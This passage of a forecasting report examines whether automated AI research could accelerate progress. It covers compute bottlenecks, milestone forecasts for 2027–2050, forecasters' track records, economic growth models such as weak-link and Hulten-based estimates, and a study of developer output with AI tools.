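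METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve the March 2026 record. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no gains that held up when checked, while GPT-5.5 improved the record by about 1% and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. The best agent was cheaper than a person only up to a budget of about $3,300. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable but many weren't very original. Newer models may do much better, but the results for the models tested fit what Anthropic's staff describe, which is that AI is more useful for helping a researcher who already has a good idea than for replacing her.

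### When would the loop keep accelerating?

So far, people have remained involved in AI research. A simple model shows what might happen if AI did all the research and the supply of chips stayed fixed.

Let S be the quality of AI software, measured so that doubling S lets the same chips do twice as much research per month. Let E be the total research effort put into the software so far. If S doubles r times whenever E doubles, then S is proportional to E^r. A low r means good ideas are quickly getting harder to find.

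To double S once, E has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). At r = 1, if researchers have put in 100 units of effort so far, the next doubling takes 100 more and the one after that takes 200. More generally, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. But the AI researchers are also twice as good as they were during the previous doubling, so they supply effort twice as fast. Dividing the extra effort by the extra speed gives the length of each doubling relative to the last:

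2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

At r = 1.2, each doubling takes about 11% less time than the last, so progress keeps accelerating. At r = 0.8, each takes about 19% longer than the last, so progress slows down. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings (a thousandfold improvement) take about three years at r = 1.2, five years at r = 1, and about 12 years at r = 0.8.

At r = 1.2, the model's doublings shorten so fast that infinitely many would fit into about four and a half years, so some physical limit would have to slow them before then.

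Progress could still be fast with an r below 1, because the size of the initial speed-up from automation can matter as much as r. Suppose that software efficiency doubled every eight months before automation, close to one of Epoch AI's estimates, and that automation suddenly cut this to one month. At r = 0.8, it would take 12 doublings for the pace to fall back to eight months. Those doublings would improve efficiency 4,000-fold in about three years, compared with eight years at the old pace.

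### The limit set by experiments

AI researchers also need computers to test their ideas. An experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may wait weeks for a training run, and hiring more researchers doesn't increase the supply of chips.

To add this limit, let research effort per month be thinking^a × compute^(1 − a), where a is the weight on thinking. If compute stays fixed, doubling software quality multiplies effort by only 2^a, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r − a) times as long as the last.

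| Change in the length of each successive doubling | r = 0.8 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments set no limit (a = 1) | 19% longer | 11% shorter |
| Thinking and compute have equal weight (a = 0.5) | 68% longer | 26% longer |
| Only compute matters (a = 0) | 138% longer | 78% longer |

With equal weights, r would have to exceed 2 for progress to keep accelerating without more chips. If compute keeps growing, as it has so far, progress would be faster than in the table.

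Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho studied several kinds of software and got about 0.8 for computer chess, where the data are unusually good, and about 1.4 for computer vision. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), reviewed evidence of this kind and concluded that r could well exceed 1. Neither chess programs nor image classifiers are a close proxy for modern language models. Estimates from past data may also be too high for a world in which compute stays fixed, because researchers had more compute every year, and some of the progress credited to their effort may have come from the extra experiments.

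The evidence on experiments is even less settled. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014–2024 to estimate how easily thinking can replace compute. Their main model implied that it can do so quite easily. When they instead assumed that useful experiments must grow with the largest models, they found that thinking could hardly replace compute. Four companies over a decade don't provide enough data to choose between the two models, and none of the companies had a ratio of researchers to chips close to what full automation would create.

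People who expect strong acceleration reply that researchers can make up for a shortage of chips by running smaller experiments, choosing them more carefully and stopping bad ones early. Better software also reduces the computing power many experiments need. But some methods that work on small models fail on large ones, and a researcher may discover this only by doing a large run.

Besiroglu doubts that research speed is the right thing to focus on. He told Patel, in *AGI is still 30 years away*, that talk of an intelligence explosion is like calling the Industrial Revolution "a horsepower explosion". Engines mattered, but so did changes in farming, transport, law and finance. His comparison is more persuasive for the whole economy than for an AI company, which can improve its software without waiting for the law to change. But an AI company still needs chips, power and data from outside.

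METR looked for such limits at Anthropic and saw no evidence that a shortage of ideas, data, training compute or compute for experiments would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It thinks there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration. It isn't confident in this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed data. Anthropic redacted the analysis, which is probably the best existing evidence on whether fixed compute would slow the loop. McCandlish has promised that Anthropic will publish its own account of how fast its models are improving and how that compares with its safety thresholds.

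## Which capabilities are expected by 2030, and how far can the forecasts be trusted?

If the research feedback loop takes hold in 2027, AI could learn most other kinds of computer work soon afterwards. Otherwise, capabilities will probably arrive at different times, and some may take decades. Forecasts for AGI therefore range from 2027 to 2050 and later. Definitions of AGI also differ, so forecasts are easier to compare one capability at a time.

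### The milestones

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, defines its milestones fairly precisely. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the software engineering milestone, the Automated Coder, as reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The AI could still make silly mistakes, as long as the company would lose more by giving it up than by losing the engineers.

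In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use the Superhuman AI Researcher as their milestone for AI research. They define it roughly as the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, forecasts a system that can train a more powerful successor with no human involved, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. A system could meet Clark's definition and still be slower than a good human team.

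For remote work, Lifland and colleagues forecast "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which would outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with outstanding forecasting records ("superforecasters"), sets a slightly lower bar in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). It defines AGI as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. This is still demanding, because an AI that could do every such job except psychotherapy would not qualify.

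Original science has no agreed milestone, but mathematics has a fairly clear one. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that a December 2024 survey asked over 1,000 published AI researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Clay Institute's Millennium problems. We can infer little from forecasts for mathematics about biology or chemistry, where researchers also have to run laboratory experiments.

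Physical work has the fewest good forecasts. Tao Lin, a researcher at Anthropic, personally expects AI to match the best human experts in almost every field by about the end of 2027. But he thinks physical labour will take longer because companies would have to design better robots and build billions of them, according to Free Press Journal's *All Humans Will Be Permanently Unemployable*. Forecasters on the site Metaculus predict when the "first general AI system" will appear, and to qualify, a system must assemble a complicated model car as well as pass written tests.

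| Capability | Forecaster and date of forecast | Forecast | Condition or status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering (Automated Coder) | Kokotajlo, April 2026 (AI Futures Project) | Median of mid-2028 | Made before METR's report on Anthropic |
| AI research (Superhuman AI Researcher) | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI research (trains its own successor) | Clark, May 2026 (The Decoder) | 30% by 2027, about 60% by the end of 2028 | No human takes part |
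| All remote work (better than top experts) | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 | Apparently the same as for their research forecast |
| All remote work (better than the 90th-percentile professional) | Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | Median of 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 |
| Original science (a famous open problem in mathematics) | Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 (Todd) | Median of about 2054 | AI-assisted proof passed computer checks in November 2026 |
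| Physical work (at scale) | Lin, 2026 (Free Press Journal) | Some time after 2027 | Companies build billions of robots |
| General AI, including the model car | Metaculus, July 2026 | October 2032 | The system is publicly announced |

The two forecasts for remote work are more than 20 years apart, and the small difference in definition can't explain that.

### The case for 2027

Eli Lifland and his colleagues changed their forecasts mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic, from which they estimate that AI is speeding up the company's progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland's median had been about 2030, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter TheZvi. After the report, they all thought 2027 was likely.

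They estimated the date in several ways. The simplest is a straight-line extension of the recent improvement in "research taste" (skill at choosing which experiments to run), which gives July or September 2027, depending on how they handle uncertainty. Extending staff-reported speed-ups gives mid-2028, and extending Anthropic's ratings of how far it has automated its research gives late 2027. These dates agree quite well, but they aren't independent, because most rely on recent data from one company.

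The group also runs a detailed model of AI progress many times with different assumptions. It kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026, and the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher in those futures was February 2027. The date moved later when the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, because in most of the futures it had first kept, the speed-up grew faster than from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months.

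However, even under Kokotajlo's assumptions, fewer than 4% of the simulated futures had a speed-up that large by November. Suppose METR's method would always produce such a figure if the speed-up were real, and would produce it one time in ten if it weren't. Someone who initially gave the speed-up a 4% chance should then raise that to only 29%, since 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.96 × 0.1) is 0.29. The filtered model treats the speed-up as certain. Lifland and colleagues have good reason to start above 4%, because they know their model is crude and are looking for what went wrong with it. But their February date is best treated as conditional on METR being right.

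OpenAI's figures are another reason for caution. On a measure similar to METR's, the company found only a small increase in how fast its models were improving, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Many OpenAI staff use tens of thousands of dollars' worth of AI a day, so one would expect a larger increase if heavy use were enough to double the pace.

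Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, also expects much faster progress within a year or two. In three public lectures in November 2026, he argued that AI is starting to automate AI research as it has already automated mathematics. He thinks this could soon produce billions of AI agents that think much faster than people and are better than the best humans at almost everything. Mathematics is a good precedent for how quickly AI can overtake experts once it becomes useful to them, though a weaker one for research that depends on long and expensive experiments.

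Clark bases his case on tests of research skills. The best systems scored 95.5% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether they can reproduce the results of published papers. Anthropic asks its models to make a small training program run faster. The average speed-up rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026, while a person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. But the best systems reached only about half the human score at turning base models into useful assistants. Clark acknowledges that AI has not yet produced an idea as important as the transformer. He thinks it may not need to, because most AI research is ordinary engineering.

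OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A target is weaker evidence than a forecast, since a company may choose it to attract staff and investors, but OpenAI did announce its "research intern" on schedule, in September 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, reports that in November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, its first public model to reach the "High" level for AI self-improvement in its own safety framework. OpenAI's researchers still rarely left high-level planning to agents, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), and a Superhuman AI Researcher would have to do that planning.

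Anthropic has predicted what it calls powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* made the prediction testable and gave it about a 6% chance of coming true. That doubt was reasonable, but according to TheZvi, Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt had also expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, which was too low if METR is right.

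Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. If nobody slows down, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. His view seems more reasonable than treating 2027 as the default, because the main evidence is very new and much of it is secret.

The condition about a slowdown could also matter a lot. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's chief executive has called on all the leading companies to slow down, and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him but Nvidia's chief executive and President Trump did not. If companies do slow down and no Superhuman AI Researcher appears in 2027, that won't show the forecast was wrong.

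### The case for later dates

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its experts in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100 and, if so, expected it in 2050. Someone who held both views would give AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 (half of 80%). The median superforecaster's date was 2047. Metaculus users, who choose which questions to answer, expected much faster progress. In late July, their median date for "weakly general AI", defined by a set of easier tests, was August 2028.

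Yann LeCun accepts that AI systems are improving but doubts that language models can lead to human-level intelligence. In September 2026, the French publication Alliancy quoted him calling them "not a viable path". His argument that they lack a good model of the physical world applies more to robots than to programming. It also doesn't rule out AGI by 2030, because developers could combine language models with something else.

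Gary Marcus called Kokotajlo's best-known scenario "a work of fiction", according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*. In the same article, Malcolm Murray, who worked on the *International AI Safety Report*, gives more useful reasons for doubt, saying that AI's abilities are uneven and that real-world inertia will delay any complete change in society. His argument about inertia applies mostly to the economy. An AI company can start using a better research agent on the day the agent finishes training, while a hospital might need years.

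Progress in AI research could also slow. *METR Time Horizons* notes that the horizons were growing about tenfold a year early in 2026, up from 3.3-fold on the older trend. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a sizable share of compute. Even with that slowdown, it expects AGI in about three years, or by about 2030.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam doubts the forecasts because of how agents perform inside AI companies. By Naam's comparison, the original forecasts behind Kokotajlo's scenario overestimated the length of real research tasks that AI could do by more than a hundredfold. He recognises that this gap is only about seven doublings, which would mean a delay of just over two years at four months per doubling. His stronger claim is that the lengths measured on real work are doubling much more slowly, so the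 gap keeps growing.

### A worked extrapolation

One formula turns a time horizon into a date:

months needed = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current horizon)

In March 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. A horizon of 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, is 3.4 doublings from 16 hours. Reaching it would take about 14 months if the horizon doubles every four months, as several recent estimates suggest, or 24 months at the older rate of one doubling every seven months.

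At 80% success, METR's figure for the same model is about 3.1 hours. The target is 54 times as long, so reaching it would take 5.75 doublings, or about 23 months at the faster rate and 40 at the slower one.

| When AI could do a one-month task | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | May 2027 | March 2028 |
| 80% success | February 2028 | July 2029 |

On the faster trend, requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays the forecast date by about ten months. Switching to the slower trend at 50% success delays it by about as much. The reliability a job needs therefore matters about as much as which trend holds, and many jobs need more than 80%. A logistic curve through METR's 50% and 80% horizons gives a 95% horizon of about half an hour, which would put a one-month task at 95% success in early 2029 on the faster trend or early 2031 on the slower one.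 These dates are rough because METR has too few failures on short tasks to estimate high reliability well.

The dates also depend on the starting point. Using Naam's figure of four hours for the 80% horizon would make them about two months earlier. A reader commenting on *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026) used nearly the same fast doubling time, 125 days, but extrapolated from a trend ending at an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. That reader predicted 80% success on one-month tasks in February 2029, a year later than the date in the table.

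Ajeya Cotra of METR thought that a 100-hour horizon by the end of 2026 was plausible, according to The Decoder. The faster trend gives about 76 hours for December, and the slower one gives 39 hours. METR gave 16 hours only as a minimum, so nobody can yet say which trend is more accurate.

The same calculation gives very different dates for real work. OpenAI's success rates implied a task length of 2.2 hours at 50% success in October 2026, doubling about every five months. At that rate, task length would reach one month in about May 2029. At 80% success, the length was 16 minutes and doubled about every 19 months, so it would reach one month around 2041. The later date is very uncertain, but someone could accept that AI is improving quickly and still expect reliable month-long work to be more than a decade away.

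### How good is the record?

In 2021, Kokotajlo wrote a forecast called *What 2026 Looks Like*. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, four years later it could pass for a garbled but basically reasonable history of what had happened. This assessment is not independent, because the blog's author, Scott Alexander, was by then writing the sequel with Kokotajlo.

The sequel, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), describes AI taking over AI research in 2027 and superintelligence following. Kokotajlo and his colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later. A forecaster can give 2027 a 15% chance, more than any other year, and still think AGI is more likely than not to arrive after 2029.

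The forecasting company FutureSearch helped with the scenario's timeline. Its forecasters expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the timeline's other forecasters did, according to Longterm Wiki's copy of its six-month review.

*Checking in on AI-2027* found that nearly everything the scenario predicted for August 2025 had happened by the end of September, though these early predictions were the easiest to check. The AI Futures Project found that measurable progress over 2025 as a whole ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. The race between companies was also closer than predicted, with the leader zero to two months ahead instead of three to nine.

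The 65% came mostly from things like benchmark scores and data centres. According to Second Thoughts, AI's effect on how fast people worked was only 17% of what was predicted. That was a serious miss, because the scenario depends on AI speeding up research. But Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's report that AI's contribution to research in 2026 was five months ahead of the scenario. Either AI became far more useful to researchers within a year, or at least one of the two figures is badly wrong.

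Revenue has also exceeded the scenario's forecast, which had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026. Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year by then, according to Todd. Overall, progress has been 70–90% as fast as in the scenario, which makes the scenario one of the more accurate forecasts.

The AI Futures Project has changed its forecast dates a lot. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than its earlier model had. An important reason was that the group now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated. Newspapers reported this as a retreat, but Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) replied in *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027* that they had never been confident in a 2027 date and that the coverage had misrepresented them.

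In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because METR had updated its measurements. The group moved its dates slightly earlier in August. In November, METR's report apparently showed the early speed-up that the group had stopped expecting, and the forecasts returned to 2027.

These forecasters rightly change their minds in response to new evidence and publish their reasons. But a single report moved Lifland's median by about three years, and another surprise could easily move it back. Their forecasts are good evidence that automated AI research could arrive before 2030, but they are too unstable to pin down the year.

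Most other forecasters underestimated the pace of progress, at least on things that are easy to measure. Todd, who founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared his own and others' forecasts with what happened. He joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in August 2025, and most other panellists were more cautious than he was.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
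|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he set his forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the new one in case the faster trend didn't last, but it did. He also underestimated how quickly low scores can rise. After a model's score rises from 2% to 4%, the next similar improvement may raise a score from 10% to 20%, but he had expected it to reach only about 12%.

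AI company leaders were a little too optimistic, but Todd found that what they forecast for the next six months usually happened within six to 18 months. Predictions of stagnation were less accurate. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted that AI would soon make great progress in mathematics, which Marcus called "pure fantasy". Within 16 months, AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Even Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving a problem of this kind by the end of 2027.

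Forecasters did much better on the economy. Todd and most of the others expected no large effect on total output or employment by now, and there has been none. This is a reason not to move every forecast date earlier just because benchmark scores have risen quickly. The panel's experts may be badly wrong about mathematics but still roughly right about how long it will take to automate every office job.

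The record also covers only 18 months, nearly all of them on the faster trend. Anyone who simply expected fast progress would have scored well, and we don't know how they would do in a slowdown. Still, the Forecasting Research Institute thinks its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The median expert's 2050 date deserves less weight than it would have two years ago, especially because the experts gave it before this autumn's results in mathematics.

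### Why do people with the same data disagree?

Much of the disagreement is about what the measurements imply. METR (2025) found that researchers were getting better at measuring AI's research skills but still disagreed about what those skills would lead to. Some economic models predict that automating AI research would pack many years of progress into a few months. Some researchers doubt the effect would be nearly that large. More benchmark scores won't settle this, because nobody has yet seen fully automated research.

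Forecasting when AI could do a job from time horizons also requires an assumption about how long a horizon the job needs. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say they don't know which horizon would amount to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Two people could agree about every model tested so far and still expect the milestone more than two years apart on the faster trend. This would happen if one thought a one-month horizon was enough and the other thought replacing an engineering team would take a ten-year horizon, which is nearly seven doublings longer.

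Forecasters also disagree about whether each doubling will take less time than the last. A good reason to think it might is that someone who can manage a one-year project has most of the skills needed for a two-year project, whereas going from one minute to two hours requires many new ones. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The 5.75 doublings needed for a one-month task at 80% success would then take about 18 months instead of 23. The difference grows for longer tasks, so it matters much more for forecasts of superintelligence than of an Automated Coder.

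Past data can help a little here. Epoch AI fits both straight and accelerating curves to part of the data, then tests how well each predicts the rest. This is better than checking which curve fits best, because a flexible curve can fit almost anything. But all the data come from a period when people were doing the research, so the test can't show what will happen once AI does most of it.

Because of these problems, Lifland and colleagues now prefer to forecast from how much AI speeds up programmers. They subtract 1 from the speed-up, since a speed-up of 1 means that AI makes no difference, and estimate how quickly the rest doubles. If programmers are 1.5 times as fast with AI, doubling the remaining 0.5 makes them twice as fast, and doubling it again makes them three times as fast. This measure is closer to what companies want to know, but most estimates of the speed-up come from programmers'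 own reports, which may be far too high.

Horizons also depend heavily on the type of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that 50% horizons are about 20 times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's tasks. The author had expected them to be only four times as long. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, horizons seemed to be a third to a half as long as METR's, and the gap didn't appear to be growing quickly. Naam finds a much larger and growing gap, partly because he looks at horizons for 80% success.

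OpenAI's next figures should help show which of them is closer to the truth. If the task length at 80% success keeps doubling every 19 months, it will be about 25 minutes in October 2027. If it starts doubling every five months, as the length at 50% success has, it will be nearly an hour and a half. That would still be far from a month, but it would make a date in the 2040s very hard to defend.

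## How much would these capabilities change growth, wages and jobs?

Output per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Estimates of AI's effect range from adding less than a tenth of a percentage point a year to raising growth to 30% a year or more. Better forecasts of AI's abilities would do little to narrow that range. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, accomplished forecasters and the public. Disagreement about AI's capabilities accounted for only 5.2% of the variation in forecasts, according to Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). Respondents mostly disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy.

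### The low estimate

The best-known low estimate comes from *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. The paper relies on Hulten's theorem, by which a small cost saving raises the productivity of the whole economy by roughly the share of the economy it affects multiplied by the average saving. Productivity here means how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital.

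Acemoglu started from an estimate that AI could help with about 20% of the work done in the US economy. He assumed that companies would find it worth automating 23% of that work within ten years, which gives 4.6% of all tasks. Experiments suggested that AI cut labour costs on such tasks by 27%, but labour is only a little over half of total costs, so the average saving in total costs is 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year.

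Newer AI systems have made several of these inputs outdated. The 27% comes from experiments with early chatbots, which helped people write office documents and answer customers. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, in which a company had to pay for a system of its own. Companies can now rent a general model. Taylor (2026) reports in *Summer 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives freely available online* that a group of economists estimates the price of AI has fallen roughly a thousandfold. The 20% dates from 2023, before agents could do hours of work on their own. Acemoglu also assumed that AI would not transform scientific research within ten years, which looks less safe after this autumn's results in mathematics.

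If companies automated three-quarters of the exposed tasks instead of 23%, and saved twice as much on each, the gain would be 15% × 28.8%, or 4.3% over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel disputed some of Acemoglu's inputs in 2024 and estimated a gain of about 0.7 percentage points a year, according to Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026).

Different inputs can raise the estimate tenfold, but not to anywhere near 30% a year. Hulten's theorem applies to savings that leave the rest of the economy largely unchanged. For example, a company that finds a cheaper way to process invoices lowers its costs once.

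### Machines that make more machines

Today, investment alone can't keep an economy growing quickly, because a second excavator is of little use without a second driver. If machines could also drive and build excavators, output could pay for more machines, which would produce more output.

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, work through models of this kind. In the simplest, machines can do everything people do, and the stock of machines grows each year by

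share of output reinvested × output per dollar of machinery − share of machines that wear out

If owners reinvest 20% of output and 5% of machines wear out each year, the stock of machines grows 5% a year when each dollar of machinery produces 50 cents of output a year. It grows 35% a year when each dollar produces $2. A $50,000 robot would produce $2 a year per dollar of its price if it did work worth $100,000 a year. If people also keep improving the machines, the growth rate rises.

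Trammell and Korinek doubt the common objection that shortages of land and raw materials would soon stop growth, since payments for natural resources make up less than 5% of income and the world uses less than a five-thousandth of the energy that reaches the ground as sunlight. But they do expect resource limits to slow growth somewhat. In a model where 5% of income always goes to resources, full automation raises the share that goes to machines from 33% to 95%. Long-run growth in this model equals the rate of technical progress divided by the share of income that doesn't go to machines, so with progress of 1% a year, growth rises from 1.5% (1 ÷ 0.67) to 20% (1 ÷ 0.05).

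In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu considered nine counterarguments to the idea that growth could become about ten times as fast as today's. They found such growth plausible if AI could replace human labour broadly, but thought high confidence in it was unwarranted, partly because of possible regulation and physical bottlenecks. *GATE* (2025), a model from Epoch AI, also includes the links from investment to compute and from compute to automation. Users can change its assumptions and see how the results change, but they can't use the model to find out which assumptions are true.

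All of these effects require AI that can do physical work as well as office work. Trammell and Korinek find that the effects on growth are much less certain if AI automates only research. The research feedback loop could therefore produce very capable software in 2028, but the wider economic effects could still be years away because they also depend on robots.

### Weak links

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones of Stanford argues that AI may well speed up growth, but expects this to take a long time because most work consists of many tasks, and the slowest ones hold back the rest. People now have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times as productive, because someone still has to decide what to calculate.

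How much a slow task holds back the others depends on what economists call the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At zero, people need tasks in fixed proportions, like one driver for each taxi. At any value below one, a single scarce essential task limits output, however plentiful the others become.

At an elasticity of one half, the arithmetic is the same as for a research project in which AI does part of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed. If tasks that make up a share s of the economy become free, output rises to

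1/(1 − s)

times its old level. Here s is the tasks' share of GDP, which may be very different from their share of a list of tasks. Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP, so unlimited free software would raise output by about 2%. Making half of GDP free would double output.

For other elasticities σ, Jones and Tonetti raise 1/(1 − s) to the power σ/(1 − σ). They prefer σ = 0.3, based on studies of how easily capital replaces labour.

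| Share of GDP that becomes free | Output multiplied by, at σ = 0.3 | At σ = 0.5 | At σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 33% (roughly, all work done at a computer) | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Partial automation therefore makes an economy richer up to a limit. Growth then falls back to the rate at which people improve at the remaining tasks, so even a few tasks that machines can't do may matter more in the long run than all the tasks they do very well. Complete automation has no such limit, because no tasks depend on people.

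The limit can still be high. If AI doubled output over 20 years, annual growth would be 3.5 percentage points higher. The calculation also assumes that everyone stays in their old job. Suppose office labour, other labour and capital each account for a third of GDP, and AI makes office work free. With an elasticity of substitution of one half, output rises by 50%. If all the office workers could do the other jobs equally well, output would double. Few accountants can become electricians quickly, so the real gain would probably start near 50% and rise over time.

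Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future. If automation continues as it has since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be without any acceleration. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes then become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. (Some physical limit would obviously come first.)

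Spending on computers provides some good evidence for weak links. Computers have become vastly more powerful since 2000, but the share of US business income that pays for them has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace everything else, businesses would probably have spent a growing share of their income on it.

The dates are much less reliable. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks businesses had automated in each decade. Those estimates imply that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, but if the true rate of automation was half as high, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. An earlier draft also appears to have put any growth explosion after 2100, according to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026).

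Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040. It makes the more basic objection that automation will come sooner than Jones assumes, and that the elasticity will stop mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. For example, a shortage of human electricians can last for decades, but factories could end a shortage of robot electricians by making more robots. Trammell and Korinek add that high wages for the remaining human tasks would make it profitable to automate those too. This is a strong argument about where the economy would end up, but a weaker one about timing, because nobody has yet built a robot that can rewire an old house.

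Most economists expect something closer to Jones's slower scenario. Karger and colleagues asked them to imagine that AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, which the economists gave a 14% chance. In that scenario, the median economist predicted growth of 3.5% a year by 2050. AI experts predicted 5.3%, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*. Growth of 3.5% would make the US economy 25% larger in 2050 than economists otherwise expect, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. With an elasticity of one half, making 20% of GDP free would be enough to produce that gain. That share seems low for machines that can do most jobs, so these economists must expect either very severe weak links or very slow adoption.

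### What has happened so far

Software development should show the effects early, because AI is good at it and companies keep detailed records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer completed.

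He and colleagues compared each developer's monthly output before and after they started using AI. They subtracted the change in output among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months, to remove the effect of anything that affected everyone. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing with use. The company did not reach its target until the tenth month. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. The additional changes were larger than before, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces.

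A colleague had to review each change before it went into the product, so the extra code doubled the load on each reviewer. Reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment, and software did more of the checking. The company didn't have to undo changes more often than before, which is reassuring, although some problems take years to appear.

This is good evidence that AI can greatly increase the amount of code a company produces. The exact size of the gain is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. The company put no limit on their AI use, so most other companies should expect a smaller gain. The gain was larger in code repositories started since 2022 and almost absent in older ones.

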